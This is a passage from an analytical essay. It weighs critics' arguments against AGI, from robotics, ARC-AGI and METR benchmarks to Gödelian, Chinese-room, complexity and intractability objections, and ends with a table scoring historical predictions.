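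A similar figure has misled people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that robots succeed in only 12 per cent of "real household tasks". eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 household activities on which the top team scored 12.4 per cent. The activities are realistic, but the benchmark runs in a simulator, so nobody measured this rate in homes.

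Performance usually drops when the surroundings change. In *X2Real* (2026), another simulated benchmark, the score of the developers' own program fell from 53.9 to 34.3 per cent when they varied the conditions beyond those in its training. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five general-purpose programs, without further training, on tasks that need some everyday judgement, such as picking up a partly hidden object. None scored above 30 per cent on any task.

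In November 2026, StellarEdge AI reported a much better result with a general model. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controls a simulated robot through a harness, a program that connects a model to its task. Astra uses it to measure objects' positions from several camera views and to preview each movement. If the arm strays too far from the plan, the harness stops it and reports the error, and Astra tries again from that point. The table compares the results with those of the earlier programs and of experts using remote control.

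| Source | Setting | Best machine | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, July | 18 tasks on real robots | 12.8% | 100% |
| Chen and colleagues, July | 42 simulated tasks | 8.8% | 76.0% |
| *Auriga Technical Report*, November | The same 42 simulated tasks | 57.7% | 76.0% |

With a simpler harness, Astra succeeded only 22.5 per cent of the time. When it could move objects directly, without using the arm, its success rate rose to 76.2 per cent. So Astra usually planned the right actions, but the arm would miss a grasp by a few millimetres or knock against the rim of a container. Moravec described a similar gap between reasoning and motor skill.

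These are the company's own figures, and they come from a simulation that pauses while Astra examines the scene and previews its movements, which would not happen in the real world. The developers also improved the harness over 13 rounds of studying its failures on the benchmark, although they say they added nothing specific to any task. The same harness reached 73.2 per cent on a second benchmark set in unfamiliar simulated kitchens, so it was not merely fitted to the first.

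Evidence from real homes is thinner. Physical Intelligence says that its π0.5 model can do various chores in homes absent from its training data, though not always on the first try. The company's *π0.7* (2026) reports "first signs" that a newer model can recombine skills to do tasks it never trained on. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, this model succeeded in 80 per cent of its attempts to fold T-shirts on a type of robot for which the company had collected no folding data. The company says this matches experienced operators on their first attempt with that robot. But one customer quoted by Physical Intelligence still employs a "remote intervention team" to help when its robots get stuck.

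The general barrier would fall if a robot could do ordinary chores in homes it had never seen, without remote help, about as reliably as a person controlling the same robot. Someone other than its maker would have to choose the homes and the chores.

### Learning unfamiliar tasks

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by giving a system enough knowledge or practice. Deep Blue, for example, was very good at chess but could not have learned checkers. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns limited experience into skill at new tasks.

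He designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules involve ideas young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Because every puzzle is different, memorising old answers should not help much.

Chollet thought language models mostly retrieved and recombined patterns from their training, and that making them larger would not let them handle real novelty. The evidence supported him in June 2024, when he helped launch a million-dollar prize for the ARC-AGI test and GPT-4o was scoring about 5 per cent. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent within the contest's spending limit and 87.5 per cent with far more computing. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had not seen before.

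A harder version followed in March 2025. Models at first scored below 5 per cent on it, but GPT-5.2 passed 50 per cent by the end of the year. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported a best score below 1 per cent when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July.

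In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the same games with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the conversation when it gets long.

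| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning helped a great deal when the model kept only its notes, but hardly at all when it kept everything. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the provider's harness with no reasoning effort still beat the best standard result by 34 points. So the standard score seems to reflect mostly how much information Astra loses between moves, and much less whether it can work out the rules. OpenAI had found the same weakness in an earlier model, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies the two settings as retaining reasoning and compressing long conversations.

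The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. TNW admits that it, like other outlets, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. But the higher score is the relevant one for judging whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game, because the added features give no hints about the games. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. Perhaps it should, but the human players did not have to forget their reasoning after every move.

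ARC Prize had also expected people to need fewer actions than machines. It tested about 500 members of the public, and Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. This comparison covers only what happens during the game. Chollet's definition also includes earlier experience, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar puzzles Astra was trained on.

Chollet's claim was about which methods would work. He never said that machines could not pass his test, and he expected programs that combined learned intuition with search to succeed. The models that passed are still language models, but their developers also trained them to reason at length, which Chollet regarded as a real departure from the models he had criticised. His defenders can therefore correctly say that scale alone never solved his test, but a critic who in 2024 advised people to look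 for something very different from language models would have misdirected them.

In December 2024 Chollet proposed a better criterion for AGI, which is that it will have arrived when nobody can any longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for machines. By that standard the barrier still stands, since at least the tasks with bowls and mugs remain. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It said before the games were solved that solving them would not prove AGI, so it is not changing its standard now. Still, the first version of the benchmark lasted about five years, and the third lasted six months.

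### Reliability over long work

LeCun has argued since 2023 that errors must accumulate in a language model, because it writes its answer piece by piece. If each piece has a probability *e* of going irrecoverably wrong, the probability that an answer of *n* pieces is right is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If the chance of an error in each piece, *e*, is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces is right 37 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 pieces almost never. LeCun concluded that the design of language models was doomed. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that no error can be undone. A programmer makes a mistake every few minutes, then runs the program, sees that it fails and fixes it. Language models can now do this too, so the argument does not set a fixed limit on the length of their work.

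METR, a research organisation in California, measures that length. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and record which of those tasks a model completes. They fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A horizon of two hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model takes.

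Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, so METR also reports where the curve crosses 80 per cent. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that one could predict this second horizon by assuming that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The task length for a success rate *p* would then be

*T*(*p*) = *T*(50%) × ln *p* ÷ ln 0.5

which makes the 80 per cent horizon about a third of the 50 per cent one, and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth. A model with a 16-hour horizon could be trusted 99 times in 100 only with tasks of about 14 minutes.

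The gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons can be wider than Ord's formula predicts. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The formula would have put the 80 per cent horizon at about an hour and a half. The model may have been very good at some kinds of long task and bad at certain shorter ones, in which case a user who knew its strengths could rely on it for some tasks longer than 27 minutes.

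In May 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks are that long, so success or failure on a handful can move the estimate by many hours. METR also had to estimate how long a person would take on many of the longest tasks. The best models are therefore near the limit of what these tasks can measure, and the results cannot show whether the models could do a month's work.

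The scale also leaves out how often people fail, because METR bases its times on those who succeeded. In the Stanford HAI report, the best AI score on a test of ordinary computer tasks rose from roughly 12 to 66.3 per cent. That is still a failure rate of about one in three, but people scored only about six points higher.

AI has done less well in field studies than on benchmarks. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who did 246 real tasks on software they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. By February 2026 METR's newer data suggested a real speed-up, but METR could no longer measure the effect properly because many programmers refused to do tasks without AI.

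In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the *Remote Labor Index*, which tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects in areas such as design, architecture and video. The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of them to a standard that a client would accept. That result is over a year old, and today's models would surely do better. The test is still a better kind than most, because paying clients had set the projects and nobody had simplified them for a machine.

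This barrier would fall if a machine completed projects that take a professional several weeks, and clients accepted its work as often as the professional's. The critics have good evidence that the barrier stands today but little reason to expect it to last.

### Independent research and invention

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wrote in March 2025 that current methods would not produce an Einstein. He thought language models were like excellent students, who answer the questions they are given, while great scientists ask questions nobody has thought of and doubt what everyone else accepts. Wolf was criticising how developers train and test these models, so this too is a method claim.

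Progress appears rapid from the laboratories' own figures. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to classify it. OpenAI said that month that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the priorities and had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

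Outside checks are fewer and less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and researchers may judge harshly any answer that differs from their own. Still, the study suggests that these agents were better at running experiments than at judging what the experiments had shown.

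An earlier study by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang found something similar. Expert reviewers had rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. The team then had 43 researchers carry out ideas of both kinds, spending over 100 hours on each. Once reviewers had seen the results, their scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human experts' ideas. The model dated from 2024, so newer models may choose better ideas.

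Machines have got furthest in mathematics, where proofs can be checked. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the newer model has also helped to solve long-standing problems. If the proof of the conjecture is correct, it fulfils Simon's prediction about an important new theorem much more clearly than EQP's result did, though about half a century late. It does not answer Wolf's objection, because people had posed the conjecture and already agreed that it mattered.

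To overcome Wolf's barrier, a machine would have to choose a question that nobody had given it and produce an answer that other scientists found worth building on. Judges should not know who did the work, and someone should count the failures as well as the successes. Most human researchers never produce anything like Einstein's work either, so a machine could replace a typical research team, and match skilled humans as AGI requires, without overcoming the barrier.

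### Are language models the wrong path?

LeCun's current claim covers all of these tasks. In September 2026 the French magazine *Alliancy* reported him as saying that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He had left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, a company that builds a different kind of system. He thinks a machine needs a world model, an internal model of its surroundings that it can use to predict the results of its actions and plan. He wants it to learn this model mainly from video, by predicting the important features of what comes next rather than every pixel.

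One of his arguments compares quantities of data. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and receives about 20 million bytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10^15 bytes in all. The text used to train a large language model in 2024 came to about 2 × 10^13 bytes, around a fiftieth as much. But most visual data is repetitive, while people write text to convey information. Children who are born blind also learn to reason and talk, which would be hard to explain if intelligence depended on the number of bytes seen. The comparison is better evidence about physical skill, because text contains little information about things like how hard to grip a glass.

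The robot results partly support LeCun. Astra correctly identified where the objects should go far more often than it got an arm to put them there. But a better harness more than doubled its success rate without any change to the model, so much of the failure came from poor measurements and feedback. Astra's performance in the ARC games is harder for him to explain. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact "world models", with rules for how objects behaved, and used them to plan. LeCun can reply that a grid game with fixed rules is much closer to text than a kitchen is.

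Some evidence also supports his alternative. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, with success rates of roughly 65 to 80 per cent. These tasks were simple, and no system of this kind has yet shown a range close to that of a language model. Other developers build robot programs from video-generating models, which LeCun considers the wrong way to learn about the world. So far those programs have no clear advantage, and one of them, DreamZero, completed under 5 per cent of tasks in *X2Real* even in familiar conditions.

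It is also becoming unclear what counts as a language model. Developers now train these systems on images and sound as well as text, reward them for solving problems, and connect them to tools. If such a system reached human level after learning from video and robots, LeCun could say it was no longer a language model, and his opponents could say it had grown out of one. To make the claim testable, LeCun would have to specify in advance which additions would prove him right.

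LeCun's record on specific tasks is poor, as the pushed table showed, but a wrong example does not refute his general claim. Even if he is right, the result is a delay while researchers develop another method. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually and has started a company to help build such machines, so his claim does not support the view that AGI will never arrive.

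## Do arguments that machine intelligence is impossible in principle succeed?

Unlike LeCun, who doubts one method but expects another to work, some critics have argued that no program could ever match the human mind. They reason from logic, philosophy or mathematics, not from what machines have failed to do, so new feats by machines do not directly refute their arguments. (Dreyfus attempted something similar with his regress arguments, but they apply only to programs that select relevant facts by rule.) Some of these critics make claims about what machines can do, and others only about what goes on inside them.

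### Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for simple arithmetic cannot prove some true statement. His example amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement." If the rules could prove it, it would be false, so consistent rules cannot prove it, and it is therefore true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that minds are different from machines. A machine has a fixed number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, so its work can in principle be written out as a formal proof. The arithmetical truths it can produce are then the theorems of some set of rules, and those rules have a Gödel statement that the machine cannot produce. Lucas claimed that a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can still see that the statement is true.

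An engineer could add the missing statement to the machine, but Lucas replied that this makes a new machine with its own Gödel statement. Even a machine that adds such statements automatically must follow some finite rule, so Gödel's method applies to the enlarged system too. Turing had objected in 1950 that catching out one machine is a petty triumph, since another machine could answer the question. Lucas answered that he was claiming only that minds are different from machines, not superior to them, and that one failure is enough to show a difference.

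The weak point is the claim that people can see that the statement is true. Gödel's reasoning shows that it is true if the rules are consistent, and a suitably programmed machine can prove that too. To know that the statement is true, a person must also know that the rules never lead to a contradiction. That is easy to believe of a short list of textbook rules, but if the brain works by rules, they must be enormously complicated, and nobody could check them. Gödel's second theorem also shows that a consistent set of rules cannot prove its own consistency. The logician Hartley Rogers therefore asked how a person could claim to know their own consistency. Hilary Putnam suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem does not apply.

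Lucas answered that people are fallible, not inconsistent. A formal system that contains a contradiction can prove anything, whereas people who notice that they have contradicted themselves retract something. He thought this gave us good informal grounds to assert our own consistency. But it shows only that people try to be consistent, and Lucas himself mentioned that naive set theory, which had seemed like common sense, turned out to contradict itself. A machine can also retract mistakes and give informal reasons. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the argument implicitly assumes that a real program is less like a person than like a perfect reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion its rules allow.

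C. H. Whiteley made the point more simply in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Other people can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude from this that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

Even if Lucas was right, his argument would put little limit on what machines can do. He accepted that people could build a machine to simulate "any desired piece of mind-like behaviour", though never one that simulates every piece, and he called the question that each machine cannot answer trivial. He also allowed that a sufficiently complicated device made of "valves and relays" might get such questions right, but he would then have said that its makers had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine in his sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument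 about Gödel’s Theorem* states that, if Lucas is correct, no machine could have the same cognitive abilities as humans. That is true only if "the same" means every one of them, and AGI has to match people only on nearly all cognitive tasks.

The physicist Roger Penrose went further than Lucas in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), arguing that mathematical understanding depends on a physical process in the brain that no computer can simulate, perhaps one described by an undiscovered theory of quantum gravity. So Penrose, unlike Lucas, expected computers to lack a useful ability. One of his illustrations was a chess position in which White has far fewer pieces but can draw by staying behind an unbroken wall of pawns. Deep Thought, the program that had beaten Levy, captured a rook with one of those pawns, which opened the wall and lost the game.

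Penrose tried to avoid the objection about consistency by assuming that mathematicians know their own reasoning is sound, then deriving a contradiction from the further assumption that they are machines. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the first assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, so the second need not be false. The physics is also doubtful. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the kind of quantum states Penrose needs would break down in a warm brain within a trillionth of a second, far too quickly to affect how neurons fire, though Penrose's supporters dispute the calculation.

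Most logicians and philosophers who have written about these arguments reject them. Nobody has found a theorem that mathematicians can prove but no computer could. A program that lists every proof from the standard axioms would eventually prove any theorem that follows from them, so the practical limit is time.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980) that running a program is never enough for "intentionality", the philosophical term for a thought or word being about something. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it prescribes in reply, and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program,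 but he still doesn't understand Chinese.

Searle regarded people as biological machines that understand because of what their brains physically do. He argued that building an artificial mind would require someone to "duplicate the causal powers of the brain", and that writing the right program would not do that. He compared a computer simulation of thought to a simulation of a fire, which burns nothing. His opponents answer that some simulations are the real thing, since a simulated calculation is still a calculation, and they think understanding is more like calculation than like fire.

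The best-known objection is the systems reply. It holds that the man in the room is only one part, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply think this assumes what Searle needs to prove. If someone asks the man in English what the last Chinese question was about, he has no idea, but if someone asks him in Chinese, he gives a sensible answer. They conclude that his head contains two systems, and that we cannot learn whether one understands by asking the other.

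Our intuitions about Searle's example may also be unreliable, because it is so far from anything we can picture. Someone doing GPT-3's calculations by hand, at one operation a second without a break, would take about 11,000 years to produce a single piece of a word. Searle could fairly reply that he sees no reason why doing the same steps faster would add understanding.

The journal printed the paper with twenty-seven commentaries, and philosophers have argued about it ever since. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 67 per cent of the philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards the view that the room does not understand, and 18 per cent accepted or leaned towards the opposite view.

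Neither side of the debate over Searle's Chinese room gives a reason to expect machines to fail at any task. Searle stipulated that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's, so a machine could do every task a person does without contradicting him. Armstrong and colleagues do extract some predictions from the intuitions behind the argument, but these predictions are mostly criticisms of the AI research of Searle's time.

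### Chomsky's examples

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay in the *New York Times* in March 2023, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that language models had "ineradicable defects". They combined a claim about the models' inner workings with examples that people could test. They thought machines might one day surpass human minds, but that this day was not close.

In "The False Promise of ChatGPT" (2023), Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull gave the example "John is too stubborn to talk to." The sentence means that nobody can reason with John, but they thought a language model might well take it to mean that John refuses to talk to anyone. Readers who tried it on ChatGPT soon posted correct interpretations. These trials were informal, and the models had probably seen the sentence with its explanation, since Chomsky had discussed it in a 1986 book. But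 language models now routinely interpret new sentences with the same structure, which would be hard to do from memory of one example.

The essay also argued that intelligence requires more than predicting that a dropped apple will fall. It requires explaining why, including what would have happened without gravity. ChatGPT could already give the textbook explanation. It may have been repeating one it had read, but most people also learned about gravity from someone else. The essay's last example was a conversation in which ChatGPT declined to say whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable for humans. The essay called this moral indifference, but companies train models to avoid taking sides on such questions and could train them to do otherwise.

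Critics also predicted that language models would learn "impossible" languages, with rules that no human language has, as easily as real ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on English and on altered versions of it. In one version, the verb's marker always came exactly four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more easily, which counts against the prediction. However, when Imry Ziv and colleagues tried more languages and more alterations in 2025, the model usually learned the real and impossible versions about equally well, so the question remains open, at least for small models.

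Chomsky argues that a program that learned every conceivable language equally well would not help linguists explain why human languages have some forms and not others, however good its English was. Even if he is right, that is no reason to expect the program to fail as a translator or a lawyer. An AGI would have to produce explanations as well as predictions, but people can test that by asking it to explain something that nobody has explained before.

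### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claim to have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the computing time it needs grows so quickly with its size that computers could solve only small cases.

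They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect examples of human behaviour and can use any method of learning, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation *s* with what a person did in it. She must find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| ÷ |*B*| + ε

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of those that would be human-like in situation *s*, and ε is a small margin. If 10 out of 100 possible replies would be human-like, choosing at random succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. She does not have to find such a program every time she tries, but if the theorem is correct, even this low standard is out of reach.

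The proof relies on a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be hard in 2022. Someone receives a supply of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. If Ingenia had a fast method of learning, anyone could solve this problem quickly by running the method on the inputs and checking whether the program it found beat a coin toss. Ingenia can therefore have no such method, assuming that no fast algorithm, even one that uses chance, can solve a large family of problems called NP-hard. Nobody has proved this assumption, but almost all computer scientists accept it.

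Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof. Hirahara's inputs can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, so the proof works only if Ingenia's method has to learn every such pattern. Ingenia set out to learn only human behaviour, which the proof never describes mathematically. If "human behaviour" were replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, the same reasoning would show that no machine can feasibly learn to label them, but neural networks have done so since 2012. The proof would also apply to telling bright pictures from dark ones.

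Van Rooij's theorem shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. But human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess, which excludes most of the patterns a general method would have to consider. A learning method can also have a built-in tendency that suits its subject, as the first networks to do well on ImageNet did. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, reports van Rooij's result with the condition that it holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That condition makes the result much easier to defend, but the result then no longer shows that AGI is infeasible.

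A defender of the argument could reply that some patterns in human behaviour are unlearnable. For instance, people can encrypt messages, and nobody can learn to predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy answers that people need pen and paper to do the encryption, and that the problem may become easy if the training examples include the intermediate steps. If the examples leave out the key, no person could predict the result either, so a machine's failure would not show that machines are less capable than people.

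*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing them were intractable, then either something extremely unlikely happened or the supposedly hard problems are easy after all. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that no feasible process leads to human-level intelligence, but not to the narrower claim that nobody can get there by learning from records of human behaviour, because evolution did not work from records. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody has proved that human behaviour is learnable.

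### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the broadest claim of all, that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They argued for it at length in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument, which has three premises:

1. Computers can only run mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a living body in a natural and social environment.
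3. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of such a system.

They support the third premise with the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average over all gamblers rises by 5 per cent a round, so a stake of £100 becomes about £13,000 after 100 rounds, but a few enormous winners account for that average. A typical gambler wins half the rounds and is left with about 50 pence.

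Machine learning relies on a similar regularity. Developers measure a model's error rate on a sample and expect about the same rate later, which is justified only if later cases come from the same source as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith argue that conversations and human environments keep changing, so no sample is ever adequate and good past performance does not guarantee good performance later.

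But the lack of a guarantee does not make success impossible. People also learn from the past without any guarantee about the future. Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond suitably to such processes "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. They are also strict materialists, so they accept that at least one physical system can respond this way. Their argument depends on whether engineers could build another without an exact model of the brain.

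Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown a practical difficulty with present mathematics, not a logical impossibility. They write that complex systems do not suit any "known type" of mathematical model, but to show that AGI will never be possible, they would have to rule out unknown types as well. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, also denies that AGI needs a perfect model. A self-driving car, for example, does not have to predict traffic exactly, only to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. He distinguishes emulation, which copies how a person does something, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. In his view, an AGI needs to come within the range of human ability, but it can do so by different means. He adds that the specialists on complex systems whom Landgrebe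 and Smith cite describe those systems as algorithmic.

Another objection is that the brain obeys the laws of physics and a computer can simulate physics. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a computer's ability to simulate physics is only a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody can measure. This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone will simulate a brain particle by particle. But they also say they do not consider a complex system uncomputable once its dynamics are known, so their claim that machine intelligence will never be achieved rests on their confidence that nobody will obtain a good enough model.

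Some critics also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. But a human brain cannot do that either, and a simulation that coped with surprises as well as the original brain would already be generally intelligent.

Landgrebe and Smith also question the evidence from benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, after its audit found faults in 59.4 per cent of 138 problems that a strong model often failed. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. When another group released a harder test with some private code, leading models solved about 23 per cent, compared with over 70 per cent on the older one. Landgrebe and Smith admit that scores fell partly because the newer test was harder. Some of the faults they mention lowered models' scores,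 because the tests rejected correct programs. They concede that bad benchmarks are not evidence that AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith make one testable prediction, that machines will fail on material unlike anything in their training. They cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study in which models failed at puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once there were too many discs. Critics pointed out that a full answer for 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write. Astra's success with unfamiliar ARC games is evidence against the prediction, although Landgrebe and Smith could answer that games with fixed rules are not the open environments they have in mind.

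### What would prevent AGI?

The table shows what would follow if each argument were sound, with AGI defined by what a system can do.

| Argument | What it would rule out | Would it prevent AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas | A machine that can do everything a mind can | No |
| Penrose | Human mathematical understanding in any computer | Yes, on computers |
| Searle | Understanding that comes from running a program alone | No |
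| Chomsky and co-authors | Sound reasoning and explanation by language models | Only by that method |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Feasible learning of human-like behaviour from examples | Only by that method |
| Landgrebe and Smith | General intelligence in any machine | Yes |

Van Rooij's theorem would leave other routes to AGI open, because AGI does not have to behave like a person. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing itself rather than from human games. The theorem does not cover this kind of learning, although it may be much harder to apply to most intellectual work, which has no final score as clear as checkmate.

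Only the arguments of Penrose and of Landgrebe and Smith would show that computers cannot reach AGI by any method, and both depend on claims that nobody has established. Penrose assumes that the brain uses physics no computer can simulate, and Landgrebe and Smith assume that no imperfect model could ever be good enough. Even if Penrose is right about the brain, engineers might one day build a device that uses the same physics, and it could be an artificial general intelligence without being a computer in his sense.

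## How accurate were the critics, compared with the optimists?

Most of the critics' claims can be checked against what happened later, though the broadest are still unsettled. The table lists eighteen of the best-known claims. For each, it gives one verdict on whether machines have overcome the barrier, by any method, and a separate verdict on the critic.

| Critic | What machines could not do | Kind of claim | Barrier | Year it fell (years elapsed) | Critic |
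|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Translate as well as an average qualified translator | In principle | Fell | 2024 (64) | Wrong |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Make significant progress at chess on a digital computer | In principle | Fell | 1997 (32) | Wrong |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Handle ordinary language and varied patterns on a digital computer | In principle | Partly fell | | Wrong |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Do the same with hand-written facts and rules | Method | Partly fell | | Right so far |
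| ALPAC, 1966 | Soon produce useful, unedited translations of scientific text | Timing | Fell | 1997 (31) | Right |
| Levy, 1968 | Beat him at chess within ten years | Timing | Fell | 1989 (21) | Right |
| Pierce, 1969 | Type what people say without a native speaker's intelligence | Method | Fell | 1997 (28) | Wrong |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Read handwriting | Timing | Fell | 2024 (51) | Partly right |
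| Lighthill, 1973 | Learn more than a tiny vocabulary from many speakers | Timing | Fell | 1976 (3) | Wrong |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Approach human hand-eye coordination in simple situations | Timing | Partly fell | | Right |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Learn and handle a large store of general knowledge before 2000 | Timing | Fell | 2020 (47) | Right |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | Beat everyone at chess with a program that only plays chess | Method | Fell | 1997 (18) | Wrong |
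| Searle, 1980 | Understand anything just by running a program | In principle | Not testable by performance | | |
| Hut, 1997 | Beat people at Go for perhaps a hundred years | Timing | Fell | 2016 (19) | Wrong |
| Chollet, 2019 | Solve unfamiliar ARC puzzles by making language models larger | Method | Fell | 2024 (5) | Right so far |
| LeCun, 2022 | Learn from text that an object moves with the table under it | Method | Fell | 2022 (under 1) | Wrong |
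| Landgrebe and Smith, 2022 | Reach AGI by any route | In principle | Stands | | Open |
| Wolf, 2025 | Do science like Einstein's with current methods | Method | Stands | | Open |

Machines have done twelve of the things critics said they could not, have partly done three and have not done two. No performance could test Searle's claim. The claims are not a random sample, because critics often become famous for being wrong and few people remember a correct warning about a minor task. Some claims also overlap, since three concern chess and two of Dreyfus's concern the same set of tasks.

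### The doubtful cases

Some of the dates depend on what the critic would have accepted. Dreyfus never said how much progress at chess would be significant, so the table uses the date a program defeated a world champion, which favors him. A program had beaten Dreyfus himself by 1967. ALPAC's word "useful" is also vague. The table uses 1997, when a free service began translating web pages for anyone, but many of the scientists in the 1973 survey were already content with unedited output, and by their standard ALPAC was wrong within seven years.

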